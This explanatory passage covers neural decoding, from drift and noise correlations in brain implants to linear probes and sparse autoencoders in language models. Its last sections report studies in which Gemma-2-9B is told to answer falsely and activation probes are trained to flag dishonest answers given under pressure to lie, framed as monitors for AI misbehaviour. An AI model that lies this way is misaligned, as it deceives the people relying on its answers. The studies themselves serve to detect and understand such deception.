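A good decoder can stop working because neural activity changes from day to day. This may be partly due to representational drift, in which the tuning of neurons gradually changes while behaviour stays the same. In a 2021 seminar listed by World Wide, the neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary said researchers had seen drift in circuits for perception, movement planning and spatial memory. He took this as a sign that many circuit configurations can do the same job, but he also found that a readout from the population of neurons could remain relatively stable.

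The three units from the earlier example show how both can be true. At hand speed s, A fired 2s spikes, B fired s and C fired 3s, and the weighted sum (2A + B + 3C)/14 gave the speed. Suppose that after a month A fires s spikes, B fires 3s and C fires 2s. The old formula now gives 11s/14, or about 1.6 when the speed is 2. Changing the weights to (A + 3B + 2C)/14 gives s again. The total is 6s before and after, so an observer who used only the total would not have noticed any drift.

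Pooling can make a signal steadier when the changes in different neurons cancel out. This may partly explain why surface electrodes can work for months with a fixed decoder. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) cites a case in which a person's surface implant recognised six spoken commands with about 90.6% accuracy for three months without recalibration. But choosing among six commands is much easier than decoding open speech, and nobody has shown the same stability for a large vocabulary.

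Willett and colleagues used electrodes inside the cortex to measure how much decoding errors increase without recalibration. A decoder trained only on earlier days got 30% of words wrong, compared with 23.8% in live tests, when it was retrained each day. Changes within a single day also mattered. With an improved language model, the error fell from 17.4% to 11.8% when the training sentences were closer in time to the test sentences.

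Card and colleagues automated the realignment. Their decoder learns a separate correction for each day, which shifts the new activity towards patterns the rest of the network can already decode. After five or six new sentences, it starts adjusting itself in the background, using sentences from that day and three earlier days. It keeps an adjustment only if accuracy improves on sentences held back for testing. The participant needed to read at most 20 set sentences at the start of a day, and often none.

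The recordings themselves also changed less than one might expect from drift in single neurons. For each electrode, Card and colleagues measured how much spike-band power changed between rest and speech, then compared these maps between days. On a scale where 1 means two maps have the same pattern, three of the four arrays stayed above 0.6 after 18 months. This measure is coarse, since an electrode could respond just as strongly to speech while its preferred phonemes changed. Unsorted recordings also don't show whether a neuron has changed its tuning or the electrode has moved slightly and now picks up a different neuron.

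Realignment supports coarse reading in that the researchers did not have to follow any particular neuron for 19 months. But it worked by changing how the decoder weighted 256 separate channels, which would have been impossible if the implant had added them all together. The decoder also needed examples in which the intended words were known, because the participant had either copied a set sentence or confirmed the text. Such examples would be much harder to get for a thought or feeling that the person cannot report reliably.

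### Companies' claims about channels and accuracy

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2 as able to decode in real time and as approaching the accuracy of surgical methods. However, The Decoder and *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (The Next Web, 2026) both report that it does not yet work in real time. Its average word error rate is 39%, compared with 1.6% for an implant used for typing. The best MEG participant's rate of 22% is comparable with that of the first large-vocabulary speech implant of 2023, so Meta's accuracy claim is more reasonable for older implants than for current ones.

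Meta also suggests that more data alone could narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data doubled. But at that rate, a volunteer who has spent 10 hours in the scanner would need a total of 20 hours for the next gain, 40 for the one after that, and 80 for the third. It is also unclear from this trend where the blurring of the signal will limit accuracy.

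Companies that make implants tend to emphasise how many channels their devices have or how much data they carry. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first user of its "high-data-rate" implant had spoken in real time, choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. That is an advance on copying set sentences, but to find out how much the extra data contributed, the company would need to retrain the decoder with channels removed, as Willett and colleagues did.

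Neuralink's experience suggests that the recording resolution an interface needs will depend on the task. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and in 2024 the company disclosed that some threads had pulled out of its first user's brain. It said it more than recovered his cursor performance by making the recording more sensitive to population signals and improving the decoder and the interface. Moving a cursor requires only two dimensions and a click, whereas speech requires distinguishing 39 phonemes in rapid succession. Card and colleagues' participant controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second with electrodes placed for speech, about as well as people with electrodes in the hand area. Excellent cursor control with few working channels is therefore not good evidence that the same channels would be enough for speech.

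## When pooled signals lose information

Adding channels to an implant does not always improve its readings, because averaging does not remove all noise and some signals cancel out in every sum. Either problem would weaken premise 2, that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what matters.

### Noise that averaging does not remove

*Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues, 2020) describes early experiments on vision in which individual neurons in the visual cortex signalled a stimulus nearly as reliably as the animal reported it. This was puzzling because an animal that averaged a hundred neurons with independent noise should have done far better than any one of them. One proposed explanation is that neurons with similar tuning share part of their noise.

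The earlier formula for the variance of a sum implies that the mean of N identically tuned units has a variance of σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. As N grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. At a ρ of 0.1, the mean of 100 units has a variance of 0.109σ², and adding more units cannot reduce it below 0.1σ², the variance that ten units with independent noise would give.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that all the neurons are tuned alike. Rumyantsev and colleagues found an average noise correlation of about 0.06 between pairs of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. If those neurons had all been tuned alike, no number of them could have carried more information than about 17 independent neurons. But the information about what the mouse was seeing kept rising up to about 1,000 cells. Differences in tuning allow a decoder to cancel much of the shared noise.

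Suppose a small change in a stimulus adds three spikes to unit A and one to unit B. A shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 5 spikes adds the same random amount to both, and each unit also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total, A + B, rises by 4 spikes, but its noise has a standard deviation of about 10. The difference, A − B, rises by only 2 spikes, but the shared disturbance cancels, leaving noise of about 1.4. An observer who can weight the units separately will detect the change fairly well, while one who has only their total will usually miss it.

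### Noise that imitates the stimulus

Now suppose the disturbance adds spikes to A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, just as the stimulus does. Every fluctuation then looks like a real change in the stimulus, and no weighting of the two units can remove it without also removing the signal. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, call this pattern differential correlation and argue that it is the only kind of noise correlation that limits the information in a large population.

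The formula for the limit follows from adding two sources of error. Let I₀ be the linear Fisher information that the population would provide without this disturbance. The best weighted sum would then estimate the stimulus with an error variance of 1/I₀. The disturbance adds a further variance, ε, that no decoder can remove:

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, and therefore I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

If I₀ grows without limit as the population gets larger, I approaches 1/ε. For example, if the disturbance typically imitates a 0.1-degree rotation of the image, ε is 0.01 and the cap is 100. I is then 50 when I₀ is 100, 91 when I₀ is 1,000, and 99 when I₀ is 10,000.

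*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* gives a good reason to expect such a cap. A large cortical population often receives its information from a much smaller sensory one, and it cannot have more information than it receives. Noise that enters with the signal travels along the same pathway, so it emerges in the same pattern as the signal.

The cap also applies to an observer who measures every cell separately, which can make coarse recording look better by comparison. Suppose that pooling cells reduces I₀ from 10,000 to 1,000. Without a cap, the observer would lose nine tenths of the information. With a cap of 100, the information falls only from 99 to 91. Shared noise of this kind therefore lowers accuracy but supports premise 2. This holds only if the pooled channels preserve the signal, and a disturbance that a weighted sum would have cancelled can still swamp a total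 of A and B.

### Do mouse neurons reach the cap?

According to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, differential correlations are probably very small and masked by other, harmless correlations, so they are hard to measure directly. Researchers instead look for their effect by checking whether information levels off as they add neurons. Recordings from mouse V1 have given conflicting answers.

| Study | Neurons recorded at once | Images shown | Does information level off? |
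|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 1,031 to 2,191 | Moving stripes, 60° apart | Yes, at about 1,000 neurons |
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273 to 386 | Faint moving stripes, 45° apart | Not within the recording, but probably in larger populations |
| *High-precision coding in visual cortex* | Up to 50,000 | Still stripes | No |
| Moosavi and colleagues | 17,631 to 21,469 | Still stripes, within 4° of one another | No, even when extrapolated |

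Rumyantsev and colleagues shuffled their trials to remove the joint fluctuations, as Liu and colleagues did in V4. Information kept growing in proportion to the number of cells in the shuffled data but reached a plateau in the real data. The largest pattern of noise was about ten times stronger than any other, but it lay almost at right angles to the signal and reduced the information only slightly. A much weaker pattern, usually the third largest, limited the information.

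Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, fitted the formula for the cap to smaller recordings. They estimated that 95% of the maximum information about the direction of movement would require tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area. This is closer to Rumyantsev and colleagues' figure of 1,000 than it seems, because on a curve of this shape, 95% takes 19 times as many neurons as 50%. If 19,000 neurons provide 95% of the maximum, 1,000 provide half.

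*High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021) found that neural activity could distinguish orientations only 0.35° apart, a difference almost 100 times smaller than mice had detected in behavioural tests. Marius Pachitariu, who worked on the study, suggested in an article from his institute, Janelia, that other groups had found a limit because they recorded from fewer neurons.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed data from five mice in that project. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons would add about 43%, compared with 100% if each neuron contributed independently. The method of Rumyantsev and colleagues, which reduces the recording to a few dimensions before measuring the information, produced a false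 plateau when they applied it to simulated data in which information had no limit. They argue that because I₀ could follow any rising curve, a good fit to the formula for the cap does not prove that the cap exists.

These are serious objections to the earlier evidence, but Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate. In that same mouse, they estimated how the noise lines up with the signal from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons. They accept that the information available from the retina and the number of neurons in the brain must eventually impose a limit. The dispute is about whether shared noise within the cortex imposes one sooner. For now, it doesn't seem to for fine differences between high-quality images, at least up to about 20,000 neurons.

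For someone designing an implant, the slow growth of information with the number of neurons recorded matters more than whether that growth ever stops. If information grows as the square root of the number of neurons, recording a hundredth of them captures a tenth of the information, which is enough for only some purposes. The choice of neurons also matters. Kafashan and colleagues recovered 90% of the recorded information about one pair of directions from about 30% of the neurons by picking the best ones. The same neurons provided only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair, and no selection was much better than a random one across all directions.

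### How many dimensions does the activity have?

Even without noise, a few channels could miss signals that occupy many dimensions. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals saw 2,800 natural images. They ranked the dimensions of the responses by how much variance each explained. The variance fell slowly, roughly as 1/n for the nth dimension, with no point beyond which the rest could be ignored.

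If the variance followed 1/n exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first 10 would account for 34% of it, the first 100 for 61% and the first 1,000 for 88%. The 10 to 15 dimensions that captured 90% of the activity in the motor cortex would capture far less here, although those monkeys were making only a few similar reaches.

Pooling is most likely to lose signals in the later dimensions. The 100th dimension has 1% of the variance of the first, so its typical swings are a tenth as large, and the distortion from mixed channels can hide them. An observer with few channels might distinguish a forest from a street but not one patch of bark from another.

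A dimension of neural activity with a weak signal can also be informative if its noise is even weaker. Kafashan and colleagues found that the few dimensions in which activity fluctuated most contained a smaller share of the information about the stimulus than of the total fluctuation. Researchers who keep only those dimensions may therefore discard information they recorded.

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, by Mark Humphries, distinguishes two claims. The weak principle is that describing many neurons with a few dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of data. The strong principle is that the brain itself computes with those few dimensions, and uses many neurons only because single neurons are fragile and unreliable. If the strong principle is true, the tuning of any one neuron is a by-product of its contribution to the collective signal, and an observer can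 capture what the brain uses by measuring that signal.

Several findings support the strong principle. Destroying a few neurons often has little effect on a circuit. In an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, monkeys learned to control a cursor much more easily when the required activity stayed within the few dimensions their neurons already used. But it is hard to explain under the strong principle why the mouse cortex needs 117 genetically distinct classes of neuron, or why some sensory neurons time their spikes to within tens of microseconds. Stringer and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with it, at least in V1.

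Humphries shows how easily the choice of method can determine how many dimensions neural activity appears to have. In a separate recording of spontaneous activity from about 10,000 V1 neurons, 128 dimensions accounted for about 86% of the variance. He describes this as roughly a tenth of the possible dimensions, although 128 out of 10,000 is nearer to a hundredth. Each measurement covered half a second, so finer differences in timing could have added many more dimensions. But 128 could also be an overestimate, because the method assumed that the activity lay on a flat surface. A curved surface, like a crisp, takes up three dimensions of space, but two are enough to describe a position on it.

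His proposed test is to record from ever larger populations. The number of dimensions should stop rising if the strong principle is right and keep rising if the weak one is. Moosavi and colleagues cite recordings of ongoing activity in the mouse forebrain. The number of reliable dimensions was still rising at about a million neurons, which counts against the strong principle for those areas.

However, Premise 2 does not depend on the strong principle. The brain could use thousands of dimensions while a cursor's movement depends on two, and an observer who wants only the movement can ignore the rest. High dimensionality is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to recover everything a brain area represents from a few hundred channels, or who doesn't know in advance which signal will matter.

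### Information that depends on telling cells apart

Correlations between neurons can also help an observer. In *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2013) modelled a population in which each cell fires either one spike or none in a short window. Half the cells respond more strongly to a target, such as one's own cat, and the other half to a distracter, such as any other cat.

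Suppose each half has 50 cells, and each cell fires with probability 0.6 for the image it prefers and 0.4 for the other. The target then produces an average of 30 spikes from the half that prefers it and 20 from the other half, and the distracter produces the reverse. An observer can guess the image by checking which half fired more. If the cells are independent, the difference between the two counts averages 10 spikes with a standard deviation of 4.9, and by a normal approximation the guess is wrong about once in 48 trials.

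If the noise correlation is 0.01 within each group and 0.025 between the groups, the two counts tend to rise and fall together, and much of the noise cancels when the observer subtracts one from the other. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.4, and the guess is wrong only about once in 66,000 trials. Raising the correlation between groups to 0.029 lowers the error rate to about one in 10²⁴. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry found improvements of similar size in populations of fewer than 100 cells, with correlations well within the range experimenters have measured.

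As with the opposed pair, the total spike count can't distinguish the two images, because both produce an average of 50 spikes. Partial mixing is nearly as bad. If one electrode picked up 30 cells from the first group and 20 from the second, and another picked up the rest, the difference between their counts would average only 2 spikes, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The observer would be wrong about 34% of the time, even with the correlations that had reduced the error to one in 66,000.

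However, the successful observer needs only the sum for each of the two groups and doesn't have to measure each of the 100 cells. Pooling does no harm in this model as long as the cells within each channel share the same preference, which an electrode usually can't ensure.

There is less evidence that real populations benefit in this way. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) lists recordings from the retina and the cortex in which particular patterns of correlation improved coding. In mouse V1, by contrast, Kafashan and colleagues found that shuffling away the correlations increased the information in every dataset. Rumyantsev and colleagues found that a decoder ignoring noise correlations did nearly as well as the best linear one. But their simpler decoder still gave each cell its own weight, so its success does not mean that unweighted sums would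 have worked.

Moosavi and colleagues prove that a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can still increase the information in a population if it shares noise with neurons that do respond. A decoder can use that neuron's activity to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. In a plain sum, the same neuron would only add noise.

Pooled signals can sometimes reveal correlations that are invisible in any one cell. If the correlation between each pair of 100 units rises from zero to 0.1 while each unit fluctuates as much as before, the variance of their total increases almost elevenfold. This helps explain why brain imaging researchers have become interested in correlations. *Neural population coding* describes a proposal that visual neurons fluctuate together differently depending on whether they respond to the same object or to separate ones. If so, a coarse signal might show that something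 in the image had changed, but not which neurons were involved.

### A chip with almost no redundancy

A system can also have no redundancy. A computer stores a number from 0 to 255 in eight on-off switches. The numbers 7, 131 and 224 all have exactly three switches on, as do 53 others. If all 256 numbers are equally likely, counting the switches that are on provides about 2.5 of the 8 bits needed to identify the number. Measuring four of the switches provides 4 bits and gives no information about the other four. All the switches jointly carry the number, as premise 1 requires, but it can't be recovered from their sum or from a sample of them.

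In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. Because engineers had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording could compare each method's results with how the chip was known to work.

To imitate a coarse electrode, they added up the switching of all the transistors in a region of the chip and smoothed the result. The pooled signals had rhythms that differed between regions, much like those in brain recordings. An observer could have told from these signals that the chip was active and that its regions behaved differently, but not which instruction the chip was carrying out, what numbers it was storing, or how it produced the game.

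Jonas and Kording also removed the transistors one at a time. Nearly half of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect on any of them. The rest affected only some games. A transistor whose removal affected only Donkey Kong might perform a small step in arithmetic that the other games didn't use, so a researcher who called it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be wrong about its function.

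Jonas and Kording's study, often taken as a warning against pooling, is just as discouraging about single units. They had the exact state of every transistor at every moment, but standard analyses of this complete record did not explain how the processor worked. One analysis that searched the whole record for shared patterns did find some real features, including the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step.

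Sceptics doubt that a failure on this chip predicts a failure in brains. The chip's designers had reliable parts and little space, so they had no reason to store the same number many times. A brain has to keep working even though its cells are noisy and can die. Jonas and Kording acknowledged other differences, including that a brain does far more in parallel and that a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. Six separate groups of cells in the salamander retina could each track the same moving bar, but no four of the computer's eight switches can replace the other four. The chip shows that premise 2 can fail in a system that computes. How often it fails in a brain depends on how redundant the particular signal is, and researchers have to measure that in the brain itself.

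## Reading artificial networks with simple decoders

Premise 2 is that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what matters. Researchers can measure an artificial network's activations exactly, so for these networks the premise becomes a question about interpretation, namely whether a few weighted sums can show what a network represents when nobody knows what its individual units do. They often can, but they reveal much less about how the network works, and they may fail on inputs unlike those used to fit them.

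### Training and testing a linear probe

A researcher needs labeled examples to train a linear probe. Suppose the task is to tell happy texts from angry ones using two units.

| Text | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, for training | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Happy, for training | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Angry, for training | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Angry, for training | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Happy, for testing | 4 | 1 | 3 |
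| Happy, for testing | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Angry, for testing | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Angry, for testing | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Neither unit alone can separate the happy training texts from the angry ones, because each has an activation of 3 for one text of each kind. A simple way to find a better direction is to subtract the average state for angry texts, (2, 4), from the average for happy texts, (4, 2), which gives (2, −2). This points the same way as (1, −1), so the probe is A − B. With a cut-off of zero, it separates the training texts perfectly.

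The test texts show whether the rule works beyond the examples that produced it. The probe gets three of the four right, an accuracy of 75%. But both happy texts score higher than both angry ones, so the probe would have made no mistakes with a cut-off of −1.5. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC here is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

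Most researchers fit the weights by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. The method turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

and adjusts the weights, w, and the constant, b, until the training examples' correct labels get high probabilities. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from fitting accidents in the data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They mostly used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, and recorded the activations of one layer at the last token of each text. They trained decoders on up to 1,024 texts per task and tested them on at least 100 others.

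### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations represent, such as whether a text is about cats. A language model probably needs far more features than a layer has units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) examines superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit.

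Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are. When only the first feature is present, the state is (1, 0). To read a feature, an observer multiplies the state by the feature's direction, unit by unit, and adds the products. This gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. When the first two features are present, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A cut-off of 0.25 identifies the features correctly in both cases. But when all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the observer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is plausible for text because each passage is about only a few things.

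Superposition is a good reason to interpret directions instead of single units. In the example, the first unit's activity changes with all three features, and a value of −0.5 could indicate either the second or the third. A researcher who studied that unit alone would see a mixture of features, although each direction represents only one.

Superposition uses a layer's capacity to hold more features, which leaves less room for copies, so an argument from superposition is not an argument from redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain that a network can make its code more robust by repeating information, but then carries less information in total. They trained image networks with dropout, which silences random units during training, and found that random weighted sums of the activations then captured more of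 the input. This fits their hypothesis that redundant codes are easier for linear probes to read.

The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the direction in which the feature moves the state, so a good probe is not necessarily a good direction for steering. Suppose a text about cats adds 1 to unit A, and a happy text adds 1 to both A and B. The probe A − B detects cats and ignores happiness, because a happy text raises both units equally. But pushing the state along the probe's direction, (1, −1), would add twice the cat direction and subtract the happy direction, since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1).

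Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing features linearly, as in these examples, from being able to read them linearly. Let m be the number of possible features and k the largest number present at once. With a nonlinear decoder, a number of units proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every feature. If each feature must have a linear probe that is accurate for every combination, the number of units must grow at least as fast as

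(k² / log k) log(m/k)

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that reading a million features, with 100 present at once, needs about 920 units with the nonlinear decoder and 20,000 with linear probes. Many language models have about 4,000 units in a layer, between the two figures. Both figures omit the formulas' constant factors, so the gap between them matters more than either number. A model could hold information that no set of linear probes could read in full, even if a probe for one particular feature worked well.

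### Sparse autoencoders as readers

A probe can find only what a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to separate a layer's features without labels. Its first part converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second part multiplies each number by a direction and adds up the results. Training favours lists that reproduce the original activations accurately and contain few non-zero entries. In the three-feature example, an ideal SAE would convert the state (0.5, 0.87) into the list (1, 1, 0). Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts for which it is largest. They thus use SAEs to try to resolve features, interpreting them one at a time, instead of resolving single units.

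If SAEs recovered the concepts a model uses, a probe built on those concepts should need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes on unusual inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by selecting the SAE features that differed most between the two classes and fitting a logistic regression to them. They added this method to five standard ones and, for each of 113 tasks, chose the method that did best on validation data. They chose the SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average AUC on test data. SAEs also gave no benefit on average when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

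SAE probes often did worse than plain ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have shown that the feature missed the phrase in French.

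The choice of comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using features from every token instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the plain probes every token too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that the positive and negative findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and build the plain probes.

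Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the failures on the directions that SAEs learn, not on the idea of separating features. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that finds, separately for each input, the few features that best reproduce the activations. The table gives the average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets.

| Model | Plain probe | SAE | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
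| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding performed best on both models, but it beat the plain probe by less than 0.2 percentage points. For tasks like these, resolving the features improves performance very little.

The differences were larger in artificial data made to test unfamiliar combinations of concepts. Suppose a probe learns to detect concept 1 from examples in which it always appears with concept 2. The probe can succeed by partly detecting concept 2, and will then make mistakes when concept 1 appears with concept 3. On such combinations, with up to about 500 concepts, the plain probe was right about 83% of the time and sparse coding 92%. With more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the right directions and did worse than the probe. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions, sparse coding stayed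 at about 97%. No public benchmark tests this for ordinary text, so it isn't clear how often real probes fail this way.

### How inaccurate the activations can be

Reading a network may require measuring every unit, but the measurements may not have to be accurate. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested how much they could disturb a layer's activations and still recover the input. They added random noise to the activations, then searched for an image or text whose activations were as close as possible to the disturbed ones. They measured the disturbance as one minus the correlation between the original and disturbed activations.

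In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, the image was still almost perfectly recoverable at a disturbance of 0.7. The correlation was then only 0.3, so the noise had about ten times the variance of the original activations (1/0.3² − 1 ≈ 10). At that level, text was also almost perfectly recoverable from the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m. Recovery from GPT-2 was less accurate, but still well above chance. The upper layers of the image networks generally tolerated less disturbance.

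Onoo and colleagues define an input's "readout representation" as the whole set of activations from which the input can be recovered. They found that this set was larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it got wrong, though they compared only eight of each. Images of pure noise had no measurable tolerance to changes in their activations. They attribute the tolerance largely to redundancy, because when a layer has many more units than the input has independent properties, the input can still be recovered even if every unit becomes less accurate.

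This supports premise 2 in one respect, because the errors in single units can be large. But the search used every unit and the network's exact weights, and we have neither for a brain. Random noise is also a mild test, because differential correlations, which imitate a real change in the input, could cause errors in the readout even if they were much smaller. The experiment also doesn't test whether the network itself would still classify the image correctly from the disturbed activations.

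### The same readout from different networks

The main objection to simple decoders is that a successful readout does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Suppose two units in one network respond to three images with the states (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The first image activates neither unit, and the other two each activate a different one. In another network, the same images produce (4, 0), (7, 4) and (0, 3), so each unit responds to two of the images. Yet the distances between the three states are 5, 5 and √50 in both networks. The second set is the first after a rotation and a shift, so for any linear probe that works on one network, there is an equally good probe for the other.

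Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced such a difference deliberately. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied the 800 units before the output. They trained some networks in the ordinary way. For the others, they added a training term that pushed units preferring the same digit to respond alike, so the units formed clusters of digit specialists. Both kinds of network identified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

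Bertram and colleagues then compared the networks using three standard similarity scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether pairs of inputs that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. CKA and Procrustes R² also compare the geometry of the population states. A fourth score treats units with similar responses as neighbours and compares how the units are organised. The table shows how similar each kind of network was to the ordinary ones, averaged over 20 random starts.

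| Score | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the three standard scores changed significantly, but the similarity in organisation fell by almost half. In the clustered networks, the output for each digit also depended on a smaller and more distinct set of units.

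The networks also seemed to behave differently. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were right 31.8% of the time and the clustered ones 28.2%. This evidence is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant when averaged over the three strongest blur levels but not at any one of them. The additional training term also sharpened the units' tuning and changed their connections, so Bertram and colleagues can't attribute the difference to clustering alone. The similarity scores are sensitive to some changes, though. When the researchers made the additional term five times stronger, RSA fell to about 0.9 while accuracy stayed above 98%.

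Bertram and colleagues also used recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex to test how many neurons are needed to reproduce the scores of the whole recorded population. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons, about 57 of the 1,139 retinal cells or 32 of the 630 V1 cells, brought the scores close to their maximum. RSA and CKA stayed near the maximum even when the 5% were chosen at random. These results are encouraging for coarse reading, but the recordings covered only 48 combinations of pattern and direction, and choosing the best 5% requires recording the whole population first.

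The scores also changed little when Bertram and colleagues took about 100 neurons from ten tight clusters of similar cells instead of from across the whole population. The exception was a classifier that identifies each stimulus from the five most similar responses. For striped patterns in one set of V1 recordings, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with clustered neurons. But each figure is an average of five samples with a standard deviation of 0.40, which could mean that the number of samples scoring 1 fell from four to one and the rest scored 0. In some other areas, the classifier did equally well or better with clustered neurons.

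Bertram and colleagues say that redundancy does not explain their results, because subsets of neurons that contributed most to the population's main pattern of activity scored much higher than those that contributed least. This rules out a population of interchangeable copies, since any 5% of those would do equally well. The neurons could still have partly overlapped, and the success of random subsets suggests that they overlapped a lot.

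These results support premise 2 but weaken the step from it to premise 4, that nobody needs to resolve single units. An observer can read the digit equally well from both kinds of network, but can't tell from the readout which kind it came from.

### Information that a network does not use

A probe can also read information that has no effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose one unit tracks the language of a text, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could identify the language perfectly from that unit, even though the unit cannot affect the network's answer.

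One of the two main ways to check what a probe's success means is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. A probe that does well on the real task but badly on the control task is more likely to be reading something the network has represented, though this doesn't show that the network uses it.

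To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed this information and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the model.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied an intervention to a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told a version of Gemma-2-9B to give the wrong "True" or "False" answer to factual statements. They then ranked the model's SAE features once by how strongly the probe's weights responded to each feature, and once by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

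Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features from the activations. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, even though it shifted the probe's output much more. Deleting random features changed 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features.

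The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful finding is that the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features those were. Deleting the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so it did not make the model more honest.

A deletion can also change nothing even when the network normally uses what was deleted, because a backup component may take over, as in GPT-2-small. This makes it easier to show that a network uses some information than to show that it doesn't.

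### When prediction is enough

Someone who only wants a warning may not care whether the signal a probe reads causes the behavior. A barometer helps forecast storms without causing them, and a probe that reliably detects dishonest answers would be useful even if it read a side effect of dishonesty. On this view, Bertram and colleagues' two kinds of network are equally suitable for monitoring, since a probe can read the digit in both.

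In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how little data such a monitor needs. They trained probes to detect spam emails and, in a larger model, answers that contradicted those the model gave when it was not pressured to lie. Real misbehaviour may be rare, so they used as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples.

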